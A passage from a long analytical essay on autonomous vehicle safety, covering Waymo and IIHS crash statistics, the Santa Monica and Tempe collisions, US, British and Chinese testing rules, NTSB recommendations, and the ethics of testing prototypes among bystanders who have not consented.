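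The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles and, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to human-driven cars of recent model years. These percentages imply that the newer cars had roughly 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall, so newer equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage.

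Several objections matter more together than any one does alone. If we drop the correction for unreported injuries and lower the human rate by another 20% to account for newer cars, the human rate falls to about 2.05 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 67% lower. If sober, attentive drivers crashed at half that human rate (an invented figure), Waymo's rate would still be about 35% lower than theirs.

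### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. TechSpot gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on 64 driverless crashes, so the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between about 60% and 76%.

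There were 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. The results varied by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and a slightly higher rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a much larger reduction in San Francisco, 90%, but its figure is for injury crashes and covers a longer period, so both results can be right.

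The study is independent of Waymo but relies on data from the company. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because it had no mileage data for other companies. The companies also write the crash reports that researchers use.

The wording of crash reports can affect which vehicle appears to have struck the other. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort federal crash reports from all operators and identify the striking vehicle in each. The recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified it that way in only seven of them based on the company's description.

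Because mileage data were missing, Jang studied what kinds of crashes the cars have instead of how often they crash. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. This fits Waymo's smaller improvement in rear-end crashes, since other drivers probably cause most of them by running into its cars. Waymo's rate of rear-end injury crashes, including any caused by its own braking, is still about half the human rate.

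Jang's study also shows why "driverless cars" often means Waymo's cars. In the federal data, Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects only "none" for 2021 to 2024 gets 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. This leaves out Cruise's driverless crashes, including any like the San Francisco dragging.

### Empty cars and extra traffic

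A crash can injure fewer people when one of the cars is empty. Jang found that 52% of crashes with a driverless car involved an empty one. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those with a driverless car and 66% of those with human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars carrying passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

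Waymo replies that its airbag results show a similar reduction, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. The pedestrian and cyclist results are also hard to explain by the lack of passengers, because an empty car can injure someone in the road as easily as an occupied one.

Empty miles still affect whether the service has made roads safer overall. Waymo says it avoided 841 injury crashes compared with human drivers covering the same 271 million miles. If half of those miles were empty, and passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, human drivers would have covered only half the distance. They would have had about 511 injury crashes, so Waymo would have prevented about 330.

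At Waymo's injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. But a ride that replaces a bus trip or a walk may not replace any car journey, in which case it adds a small risk. Nobody can calculate the net effect without knowing how passengers would otherwise have travelled. The effect is too small to notice nationally, because the distance Waymo's cars have driven over several years is less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in one year.

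### What the injury record cannot show

Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare deaths separately, so it counts them together with serious injuries. That category contains three crashes, so it includes at most three fatal ones. There may be others outside it, because Waymo marks a case as unknown when it cannot get the police report.

The record also provides little evidence about freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a comparison. Its cars have entered closed lanes there and could have injured road workers, but those injuries would not have changed a benchmark built on city streets. Injury counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurt nobody, such as driving past stopped school buses.

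The average can also look good even if one software version is unsafe. Waymo combines results from many versions because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to compare. A faulty update that doubled the injury rate for 5 million miles would add about three injury crashes to the 182, which is well within ordinary variation.

### The child hit in Santa Monica

Waymo also makes comparisons for individual crashes. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, one of its driverless cars hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, says that she got out of the last car in a queue, on the side away from the Waymo, and crossed quickly between that car and the SUV in front of it. She reported minor injuries.

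Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit a child near a Santa Monica elementary school. Using a model, the company estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026). An impact at 14 mph involves more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

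The advantage in Waymo's model could come from a small difference in reaction time. If the car and the human both brake at 9 m/s², the car would gain the whole advantage by braking about a quarter of a second sooner, which is plausible for a computer with a clear view.

But Waymo's comparison gives the human the same starting speed as its car. Speed makes a large difference here:

- A car that can slow from 17 to 6 mph in a given distance can stop completely in that distance from just under 16 mph. If Waymo's car had been travelling at 15 mph when the girl appeared, the same distance away, it would have stopped before reaching her.
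- A human who reacted as slowly as the one in Waymo's model, but was driving at 10 mph, would also have stopped in time.
- The same human driving at the 25 mph limit would probably have reached her before starting to brake.

These estimates assume steady braking and ignore the time brakes take to reach full force. They suggest that Waymo's car did better than a human driving at the speed limit would have, but worse than one who had slowed down for the school.

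Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby (NHTSA, 2026), which gave a careful driver good reasons to slow down. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had used appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, including whether the system keeps to posted speed limits there.

Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash, because a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. But the car had just turned from a stop sign and could have accelerated gently from 15 to 17 mph after leaving the zone. Its recorded speed at the boundary would show whether it was speeding there.

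William Riggs, a University of San Francisco academic quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, counters that many human drivers speed in school zones and would have hit the girl harder. He compares the car's driving with how people often drive, whereas NHTSA is asking how carefully it should have driven. As of late 2026, neither NHTSA nor the NTSB appears to have published a conclusion.

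Other single cases make the cars look worse than human drivers. In San Francisco in late 2025, a cat was under a Waymo car for several seconds while a woman crouched beside the car, trying to coax it out. The car then drove off and killed the cat. Critics said a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong. Companies and critics can each choose the cases that suit them, so such cases are more useful for finding faults than for judging overall safety.

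### The harm done by supervised testing

The record for cars with safety drivers is separate and much less complete. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reports that Waymo had 63 crashes in about 4.1 million test miles in California between 2015 and 2019, or 15 per million miles. That is more than four times the national rate of police-reported crashes for human-driven vehicles, but the test figure includes many minor contacts that a person would never report.

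Early comparisons gave conflicting results. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) cites a 2015 analysis that found test cars from Google, Delphi and Audi crashed more often per mile than ordinary cars. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared supervised test cars in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers and found similar crash rates. They also found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Waymo's, which is another reason not to apply Waymo's results to the whole industry.

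Supervised miles are even weaker evidence about severe harm. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators. The company considered that enough to detect only moderate or large differences, and only in the rates of less severe collisions.

Public investigations have firmly linked one bystander's death, that of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, to supervised testing of a self-driving car. Uber's cars had driven roughly 560,000 miles on the loop where she died. Average human drivers would have had about a 0.6% chance of a fatal crash over that distance. This suggests that Uber's tests were unusually dangerous, but the evidence is weaker than that figure implies because the comparison covers only one company and one route, chosen after a death had occurred there.

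One death in supervised testing would match the US average for human drivers if all companies together had driven about 92 million supervised miles. There seems to be no public total of those miles. Even with a total, a single death would be compatible with a true death rate anywhere from a fortieth to more than five times the observed rate. There may also have been deaths in countries that do not publish crash reports.

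### Why driver assistance needs its own count

Federal reports from July 2021 to November 2023 include more than 2,400 crashes of cars with driver assistance and nearly 340 of cars with automated driving systems, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). These totals can't establish which technology is more dangerous, because far more cars have driver assistance and the reports don't give the miles driven with either system on. The automated driving crashes also include both driverless cars and cars with safety drivers.

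The deaths should also be counted separately. At least three people outside the car have died in crashes in which a Tesla was reportedly using driver assistance: the woman directing traffic in Arizona in 2023, the woman in her home in Katy, Texas, and the man crossing the freeway in Vallejo. This count is incomplete, and the public evidence does not establish that the system caused any of the deaths. Adding them to Herzberg's would combine customers supervising their own cars with an employee testing a prototype. Comparing them with Waymo's mileage would count crashes against driverless cars even though a human was supposed to be watching the road.

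## Who decides whether a test may go ahead?

In the United States, each state decides whether companies may test self-driving cars on its roads. The federal regulator, NHTSA, sets safety standards for vehicles and can order recalls, but a company doesn't need its approval to start a test. If a state doesn't require an application either, as Arizona didn't from Uber, nobody in government reviews the test beforehand.

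### Federal and state powers

NHTSA sets federal minimum performance standards for new vehicles and their equipment, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. States license drivers, register vehicles and make traffic law. This division works when the driver is separate from the vehicle. In a test car, the software drives and a person supervises it, so it is unclear whether the federal or state government is responsible for checking the software and its supervision. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB warned that the public was exposed to unsafe testing when neither government checked them.

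In 2019, NHTSA had no standard for automated driving systems, and none that required automatic emergency braking. Uber therefore broke no federal standard when it switched off Volvo's emergency braking system.

Federal officials do review some vehicles before testing, because of how they are built. A vehicle without standard controls, such as a steering wheel, typically needs an NHTSA exemption before it can use public roads, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. An ordinary car with added sensors and computers typically does not. A slow shuttle with no steering wheel may therefore need federal permission, while an ordinary car with untried software can be tested at 45 mph without it.

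### Arizona and California

Arizona's governor opened the state's roads to automated cars with an executive order in August 2015. The order allowed tests with or without a person in the car, as long as someone, on board or elsewhere, could direct the car if necessary.

A second order, on 1 March 2018, set different rules for cars with and without a person inside. A company testing cars with no one inside had to send the state a written statement within 60 days of starting tests. It had to confirm that its cars met federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a reasonably safe condition if the system failed, and met the rules on registration, licensing and insurance. The state had no process for checking these statements. A company testing with a person in the car only had to follow existing law.

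Uber's car hit Elaine Herzberg 17 days later. Even the driverless statement would not have covered the main weakness in Uber's test, because companies did not have to explain in it how they would keep their operators attentive.

In October 2018, Arizona's governor set up an institute to research automated vehicles and advise on policy. But in November 2019, the NTSB found that other companies could still test in the state exactly as Uber had. In 2021, the legislature put the main provisions of the 2018 order into a statute, which still did not require a safety review before tests with a driver on board.

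California adopted its first testing rules in 2014 and added rules for driverless operation in 2018. It issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, or operation for public use. Under the rules the NTSB described in 2019, a company testing with a driver had to train its operators, have them actively monitor the car, and test in controlled conditions first. A company testing without a driver also had to monitor its cars remotely and run controlled tests that closely matched the conditions in which the cars were meant to operate. By January 2019, the state had approved 62 permits for testing with a driver and had given Waymo the only permit for driverless testing.

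In December 2016, Uber tested self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a person supervised each car. California's DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona. Strict rules in one state can therefore push a test, and its risks, to another. But California gave Uber a testing permit in March 2017, a year before the Tempe crash, so the state's review at that time did not screen out a company with serious safety problems.

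California's 2026 rules are much more demanding. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, explains that a company's safety case must now cover at least 14 areas and that the DMV will judge its substance, with outside technical help if needed. An ordinary car needs at least 100,000 test miles in total before driverless commercial service, and a heavy vehicle needs at least a million. A company must also get its permit modified before making any of seven kinds of change, such as operating on different days.

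The DMV can refuse a deployment permit unless it is satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define. The lack of a definition lets officials respond to new evidence, but companies cannot know in advance how safe their cars must be.

The rules also give officials new powers once cars are on the road. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when an automated car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

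Driver assistance falls outside this permit system. In a January draft of the testing rules, the California DMV (2026) excluded cars whose systems need a person's constant control or active monitoring. A Tesla owner supervising Full Self-Driving (FSD) therefore does not need a test permit.

### What a review can change

Pennsylvania had no testing guidance when Uber was driving in Pittsburgh before the Tempe crash. State officials told the NTSB that the crash significantly influenced the guidance they published in July 2018. That guidance called for plans to deal with tired or inattentive operators. For tests above 25 mph, a company needed either a second person in the front seat or enhanced training for a lone operator.

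Under those conditions, Uber could not have put one operator in a car at 45 mph without showing the state an enhanced training plan. Applying was voluntary, but all six companies testing in Pennsylvania applied, and the state asked each for more documents or explanations before granting a permit. The reviewers evidently found gaps in the plans. However, the NTSB knew of no comprehensive study of whether such state rules reduce crashes.

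Washington, D.C., allows tests only with a safety driver, and Waymo had driven more than 300,000 miles there by July 2026. A bill would regulate the later stages of testing. It would add a driverless phase, allow a limited passenger service by 2028 and cap the number of automated vehicles at 800 across all operators, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*. A cap limits how many bystanders an undiscovered fault can endanger.

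### What became of the NTSB's recommendations

Since 2017, NHTSA has encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments on twelve subjects, including the operating domain, testing methods and what the car does after a crash. By late 2019, only 16 companies had submitted one. The reports varied greatly in detail, and NHTSA did not evaluate them. Its guidance only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring the operator was "reasonable and appropriate".

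Jennifer Homendy, an NTSB board member, objected that there is "a big difference between the words 'should,' 'encourage to' and 'shall'", according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*. The NTSB made six recommendations after the Tempe crash:

| Number | Recipient | What the NTSB recommended | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from every company testing on public roads | NHTSA declined in March 2020 |
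| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate the assessments, including how companies monitor their operators | NHTSA declined in March 2020 |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators | No closure listed |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate applications before granting permits | No closure listed |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to require applications and expert review | Closed in December 2020 |
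| H-19-52 | Uber | Finish building its safety management system | Closed in April 2024 |

A closing date does not by itself show that the recipient followed the NTSB's recommendation. Another developer had bought Uber's self-driving unit before the NTSB closed the last one.

According to the Eno Center for Transportation, a research organisation, the Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, must answer NTSB recommendations in writing but does not have to carry them out. In its reply, NHTSA (2020) argued that developers had not agreed on how to judge the safety information in such reports. It called voluntary disclosure the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and promised to reconsider the recommendations when there was more consensus.

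NHTSA's concern about measuring the software was reasonable, because regulators still have no accepted test that shows whether a system will recognise every pedestrian. The NTSB had anticipated this objection. It accepted that standards for finished systems would be hard to write, but argued that a framework for testing was achievable. A reviewer can ask whether anyone watches the recordings of a car's operators, which doesn't require measuring the car's perception.

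In comments on a possible federal safety framework, the NTSB (2021) again called for safety information about systems under development to be available and evaluated. The agency's summary of its investigations still lists no federal requirement that companies manage the risks of testing on public roads.

### What companies must report after a crash

NHTSA relies heavily on crash reports to find faults. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report certain crashes on public roads if its automated driving or Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. It has five days from learning of a crash in which any of these things happened:

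- someone died or went to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag inflated;
- a vehicle needed towing, if the company's car had an automated driving system.

Each month, companies report the less serious crashes involving automated driving systems. These include crashes likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage. A company must also report a crash below that amount if its car hit another vehicle or object or was the only vehicle involved.

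The 2025 amendment loosened several requirements. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to send an update. They also had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however minor. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimate that annual reporting work fell 39%, from 31,319 hours to 19,208, partly because the agency expected companies to report more efficiently.

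NHTSA defended the longer deadline by saying that its own follow-up often began several days after a report and that most companies contacted it immediately about noteworthy crashes. Cruise's handling of the dragging in San Francisco only partly supports this argument. Cruise did not give a complete account under the shorter deadlines, but it also did not give one when it met with NHTSA the day after the crash.

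The amendment also makes crash trends harder to interpret. If another driver bumps a self-driving car and causes $500 of damage, the company no longer has to report it. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could therefore come from the new rules rather than safer driving.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written description of the crash. NHTSA can refuse. Without these items, outsiders cannot tell whether an update introduced a fault, whether the car was somewhere it was not designed to drive, or who did what. In Austin, Tesla's requests to withhold crash descriptions have kept outsiders from learning who did what.

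A company that reports late or incompletely risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order was issued in April 2025 and will lapse in 2028 unless NHTSA extends it.

The order does not require reports of dangerous behaviour that ends without a crash, such as passing a school bus, although NHTSA can investigate such cases when it learns of them. California's 2026 rules also require reports of system failures, hard braking and cars that stop and cannot move, so regulators there may learn of a problem before anyone is hurt.

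### Federal policy at the end of 2026

NHTSA's current framework for automated vehicles dates from April 2025. Its three principles are to put safety first, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers and enable commercial deployment, as summarised by Sedgwick (2025), a claims-management company. NHTSA's first two actions under the framework were to amend the crash-reporting order and extend an exemption programme to vehicles built in the United States, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. Neither action introduced a safety review before ordinary test cars reach the road.

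The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) records that members of Congress have introduced bills on the subject since the 114th Congress, which began in 2015. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have required safety assessments and limited the states' power to regulate how automated cars perform, but the Senate never passed it. In late 2026, Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?* reported that federal regulators had still not set clear nationwide safety rules.

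States that set their own rules may face legal challenges. Covington suggests that federal law might override some of California's design requirements, such as a two-way voice link and a visible sign that the automated system is on, because NHTSA regulates vehicle design. Some state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn California's rules, and the state's Teamsters union has threatened to sue.

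### Britain and China

Britain's approach to supervised tests has so far been closer to Arizona's than to California's. A company does not need a special permit if its car is roadworthy and insured, and if a driver or operator, inside or outside the car, is ready to take control. A government code of practice recommends writing a safety case and consulting local road authorities and the emergency services. Failing to follow the code is not itself an offence, but a court may take the failure into account.

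The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a stricter system for cars that drive without supervision. These cars need government authorisation under safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent" human drivers, which is higher than that of the average driver. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. The government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services before then.

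In China, companies apply to city authorities for permission under national rules from 2021. Cities choose the test roads and can allow driverless testing and passenger service in stages. After Baidu's robotaxis stalled in Wuhan, China suspended new permits and later resumed issuing them, according to The Straits Times. A freeze limits further exposure while officials investigate, but it holds back companies whose cars do not have the fault.

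### Review before a test or correction after a crash

Prior review takes time. California published the first draft of its new rules in August 2024 and finished them in April 2026, after a hearing and several rounds of comments, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*. Individual decisions can also be slow. Waymo waited almost nine months for the state's second approval of its larger service area.

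Delaying a test can lead to more deaths and injuries if the cars are safer than the drivers they replace. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If a service with the same record would have driven a million miles a month, each replacing a human-driven mile, a nine-month delay leads to about 28 extra injury crashes. If half the miles would have been driven empty, replacing no human driving, the figure is about 11. But a regulator can make this calculation only for a company with a long record, and delaying a newcomer might prevent crashes.

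Cost is another obstacle at the federal level. The Eno Center notes that federal agencies have to compare the costs and benefits of safety regulations, while the NTSB can make recommendations without doing so. Only one bystander's death has been firmly linked to supervised testing, so the benefits of a review can look small. If a life is valued at about $13 million, roughly the figure the Transportation Department uses, preventing one such death every ten years is worth $1.3 million a year. If each review cost $20,000 (an invented figure), that would pay for 65 a year, slightly more than the number of driver-testing permits California had approved by early 2019. A basic review could therefore be worth its cost even before counting injuries, though a full examination of the software would cost far more.

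Regulators can act quickly after a crash. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death, and California suspended Cruise about three weeks after its crash. Regulators can also use evidence from real roads that companies could not have included in their applications. This works best when a fault first shows up without hurting anyone, as when California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they entered closed lanes. If the first visible sign of a fault is a death, regulators can only protect people from later crashes.

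Prior review is better suited to hazards that people already understand, such as operators who stop watching the road. But a review that only checked documents could still have approved Uber's test, because the company had a phone ban, cameras in its cars and a three-week training course. To find the weakness, a reviewer would have had to ask how often managers watched the recordings and what they found, and then ask again after Uber removed the second person from its cars. That is why the NTSB wanted NHTSA's evaluation of testing plans to be "ongoing".

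## May bystanders be exposed to a trial they did not agree to?

A company cannot ask permission from everyone its test cars pass, so road testing needs a justification other than consent. Defenders of testing usually point to the lives that better cars could save. That is a good reason to let safe cars onto the road early, but a weaker one for accepting prototypes that may drive worse than people do, and it doesn't settle who should bear the risk during testing.

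### The case for not waiting

RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares road deaths under different rules for when automated cars may go on sale. The permissive rule allows sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver, while the strict rules require them to be 75% or 90% safer.

The model projects deaths over several decades from assumptions about how quickly people buy the cars, how quickly the cars improve, how much more people drive and whether ordinary cars also get safer. In the long run, waiting led to a similar or higher number of deaths under all the conditions the researchers explored, and in some cases to more than half a million more deaths. In the short term, the permissive rule saved more lives in nearly all conditions, according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could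 save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios, both for the United States:

| | Early start | Late start |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% better) | By 2035 | From the start |
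| Cars drive 80% of all miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early start saves 520,000 more lives. One reason is that the software learns from driving, and cars in general use cover far more miles than a small test fleet. In these two scenarios, though, most of the difference seems to come from the 20 extra years on sale. The cars that go on sale early become nearly perfect only about five years before the others, and while on sale they save an average of about 22,000 lives a year, compared with about 19,000 for the late starters.

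*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) raises the question of how to weigh small risks now against larger gains later. Someone defending road tests can use the two scenarios to get a generous estimate of the tests' benefit. If a 20-year delay leads to 520,000 more deaths, each week of delay leads to about 500 on average. A test that brought the cars to market one week sooner would then save about 500 people, while investigators have firmly linked only one bystander's death to supervised testing.

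Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, when the report came out. RAND discloses this and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

### Why the argument is weaker for prototypes

The cars in the model are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale. Nobody knows whether a prototype is safer, which is partly why the company is testing it.

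The 500 lives a week are also a gain from the whole industry's progress. One company's test may not change the date at all, because its competitors are testing too. If the test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing the date forward by a week, the expected gain is half a life, and a test that would probably kill someone no longer looks worthwhile. Even if the test were certain to bring the date forward by a week, the same arithmetic would justify killing 400 people in the process, which few people would accept.

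How a company runs its tests also matters. Uber could have kept two people in each car and recorded the same data on every trip. It switched to one operator to run more cars, but the crash in Tempe then halted its road tests for nine months. Kalra herself warned that a backlash against a crash "could grind the industry to a halt". She thought the cars should probably be introduced when they were somewhere between barely better than average and nearly perfect.

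As RAND acknowledges, there is also no accepted way to tell when a car has become 10% safer. Demonstrating even a 20% improvement in the death rate would take billions of miles of driving, so a regulator who adopted the 10% rule would have to apply it without knowing which cars qualified.

RAND considered it implausible that self-driving cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, but Waymo's record casts some doubt on that. Waymo has a comparatively small fleet and reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This figure doesn't refute RAND's model, because it covers injuries on city streets rather than deaths on all roads. It does suggest that a company can make its cars well over 10% safer than human drivers with a limited fleet. That weakens the case for selling barely better cars to everyone, but not the case for careful trials, because Waymo still had to learn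 on public roads.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object to companies exposing people to extra risk today so that others will be safer later. They call this transfer of risk from future road users to present ones ethically controversial, and ask how heavily to discount benefits that may arrive late or never.

### What consent would require

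Medical researchers normally need people's agreement before experimenting on them, even if the trial might help many future patients. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) compares three codes for such research: the Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on human beings; the Helsinki Declaration on medical research; and the Common Rule, a US federal regulation.

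All three require informed consent. The Nuremberg Code also requires researchers to rule out other ways of getting the knowledge, and to let people leave the experiment. The Helsinki Declaration requires review by an ethics committee, and compensation and treatment for people the research harms. A pedestrian near a test car cannot refuse to take part in the test or leave it. A state agency may have reviewed the test, though Arizona's agency did not review Uber's testing.

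A drug trial studies the people who take the drug, whereas a road test mainly studies the car, so the comparison with medicine isn't exact. A closer parallel might be a trial of a live vaccine that can spread to people outside the trial. But bystanders don't benefit from the engineers' focus on the car. They can still die if the test goes wrong, and nobody monitors them as doctors monitor volunteers.

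Asking everyone would not work either, because each person could veto the test. Roughly 16,800 drivers used one side of N. Mill Avenue in a day. If each had a 99.9% chance of agreeing to Uber's test, the chance that all would agree is about 1 in 20 million. Van de Poel adds that people can't give properly informed consent to a new technology when nobody knows all its risks.

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who wrote a textbook on engineering ethics, proposed a substitute for individual consent. The company would publish what a rational person needs to know, and a group representing the people affected would consent for them. Van de Poel points out that they left the voting rule unclear. If the group has to be unanimous, one member can still block the test. If a majority is enough, the outvoted members have not consented, though the vote may be a fair way to decide.

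### How a road test differs from ordinary traffic

Drivers already expose pedestrians to danger without asking them. Learner drivers are perhaps the nearest comparison, because they drive worse than average and use public roads to improve. If we let them practise among people who never agreed to it, lack of consent alone cannot justify banning test cars.

Most people get something in return for the risks of ordinary traffic. They drive, take buses or receive deliveries, and they impose some of those risks on others. The Uber car in Tempe was carrying no passengers or goods. It was on the road to help Uber develop a product, and the company would have kept the profits.

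Profit alone can't be the difference, though, because a delivery firm also exposes pedestrians to its vans for profit, and hardly anyone thinks it needs their consent. How much people know about the risk seems more important. Insurers can estimate how often van drivers crash, but nobody can give a reliable crash rate for a new prototype. A careless van driver also endangers only the people near one van, while a software fault is present in every car that runs the same software.

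Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that the United States tolerates young drivers partly because they are a small share of drivers and mature within a few years. A self-driving fleet that drove like 18-year-olds and made up most of the traffic could make roads more dangerous for a long time.

Profit does affect who should set the limits. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) gives firms' focus on satisfying consumers as a reason to doubt that they will accept ethical restrictions that cost them money. A robotaxi company's consumers are its passengers, so a pedestrian who dislikes how its cars drive cannot influence it by refusing to buy. In slides on the ethics of self-driving cars, Koopman (2023) ranks deployment governance (who decides when to deploy, and on what basis) as the main ethical issue and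 notes the lack of independent technical oversight.

### Approving cars as if they were drugs

London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, propose an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. A standard for brakes depends on engineers knowing the conditions in which the brakes have to work. But a self-driving car has to recognise for itself what kind of situation it is in, and nobody can list every situation beforehand. Regulators face a similar problem with a new drug, since nobody knows exactly when or why it will work.

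The agency would approve what London and Danks call an "ensemble", which is the hardware and software together with the conditions the developer expects the car to handle. A delivery truck that runs between a few depots is one ensemble. The same truck sent to any address in the city is another, and needs a new evaluation. Testing would have three stages:

1. **Early-phase testing** takes place in simulators and at controlled sites, where developers look for the conditions in which the car fails.
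2. **Transitional testing** takes place on real roads under close monitoring. It starts in easy conditions and deliberately adds harder ones, and it ends only when the agency agrees that the car is ready.
3. **Confirmatory testing** measures how reliably the car drives in uncontrolled traffic. Trained engineers supervise at first, and the developer investigates each time they step in.

The agency could demand all the developer's data, while keeping trade secrets confidential. It could also restrict the car to conditions in which it had met the agency's benchmarks, and order changes after approval. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Ethics Experts Propose Driverless Car Regulations Similar To Drug Approval Process* compares the first road tests to "in-human" studies, with trained people as "co-pilots".

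London and Danks admit that their final stage still involves experimenting on people who never agreed, and they call this a legitimate ethical concern. They reply that some learning has to happen on real roads, and that an agency with the power to halt a test can act for the public. Bystanders would have the agency's protection instead of a choice, so the scheme depends on how well the agency protects them. London and Danks expect the scheme to slow some development, and they worry that the industry might come to control the agency.

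Software also changes more often than drugs do. London and Danks want a new evaluation whenever any part of the ensemble changes, which could mean one for every update. An agency would be tempted to skip the evaluation for small changes, and could miss a dangerous one. The update that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses might have looked small.

### Sixteen conditions for experimenting on the public

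van de Poel begins with a dilemma described by David Collingridge in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change. van de Poel therefore recommends introducing it gradually, as an experiment on society, and learning from the results. He derives sixteen conditions for such experiments from four principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly.

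He mentions automated vehicles only as an example. The assessments of road testing in this table are not his:

| Condition | Road testing |
|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn | Some faults appear only in traffic, but Uber might have found its jaywalking fault with the dummies it already owned. |
| 2. Monitoring that respects privacy | Test cars record a great deal, including passers-by. Uber's managers rarely watched the recordings of their operators. |
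| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Companies can update or ground a fleet quickly. Regulators have had to make some of them stop. |
| 4. Containment of risk | Low speeds and two-person crews help. Uber drove at up to 45 mph with one operator and Volvo's braking system off. |
| 5. Gradual scaling | Waymo widened its service over years, but a single faulty update can reach thousands of cars. |
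| 6. Flexibility and no lock-in | A small trial is easy to abandon. A service that people rely on and investors have paid for is much harder to withdraw. |
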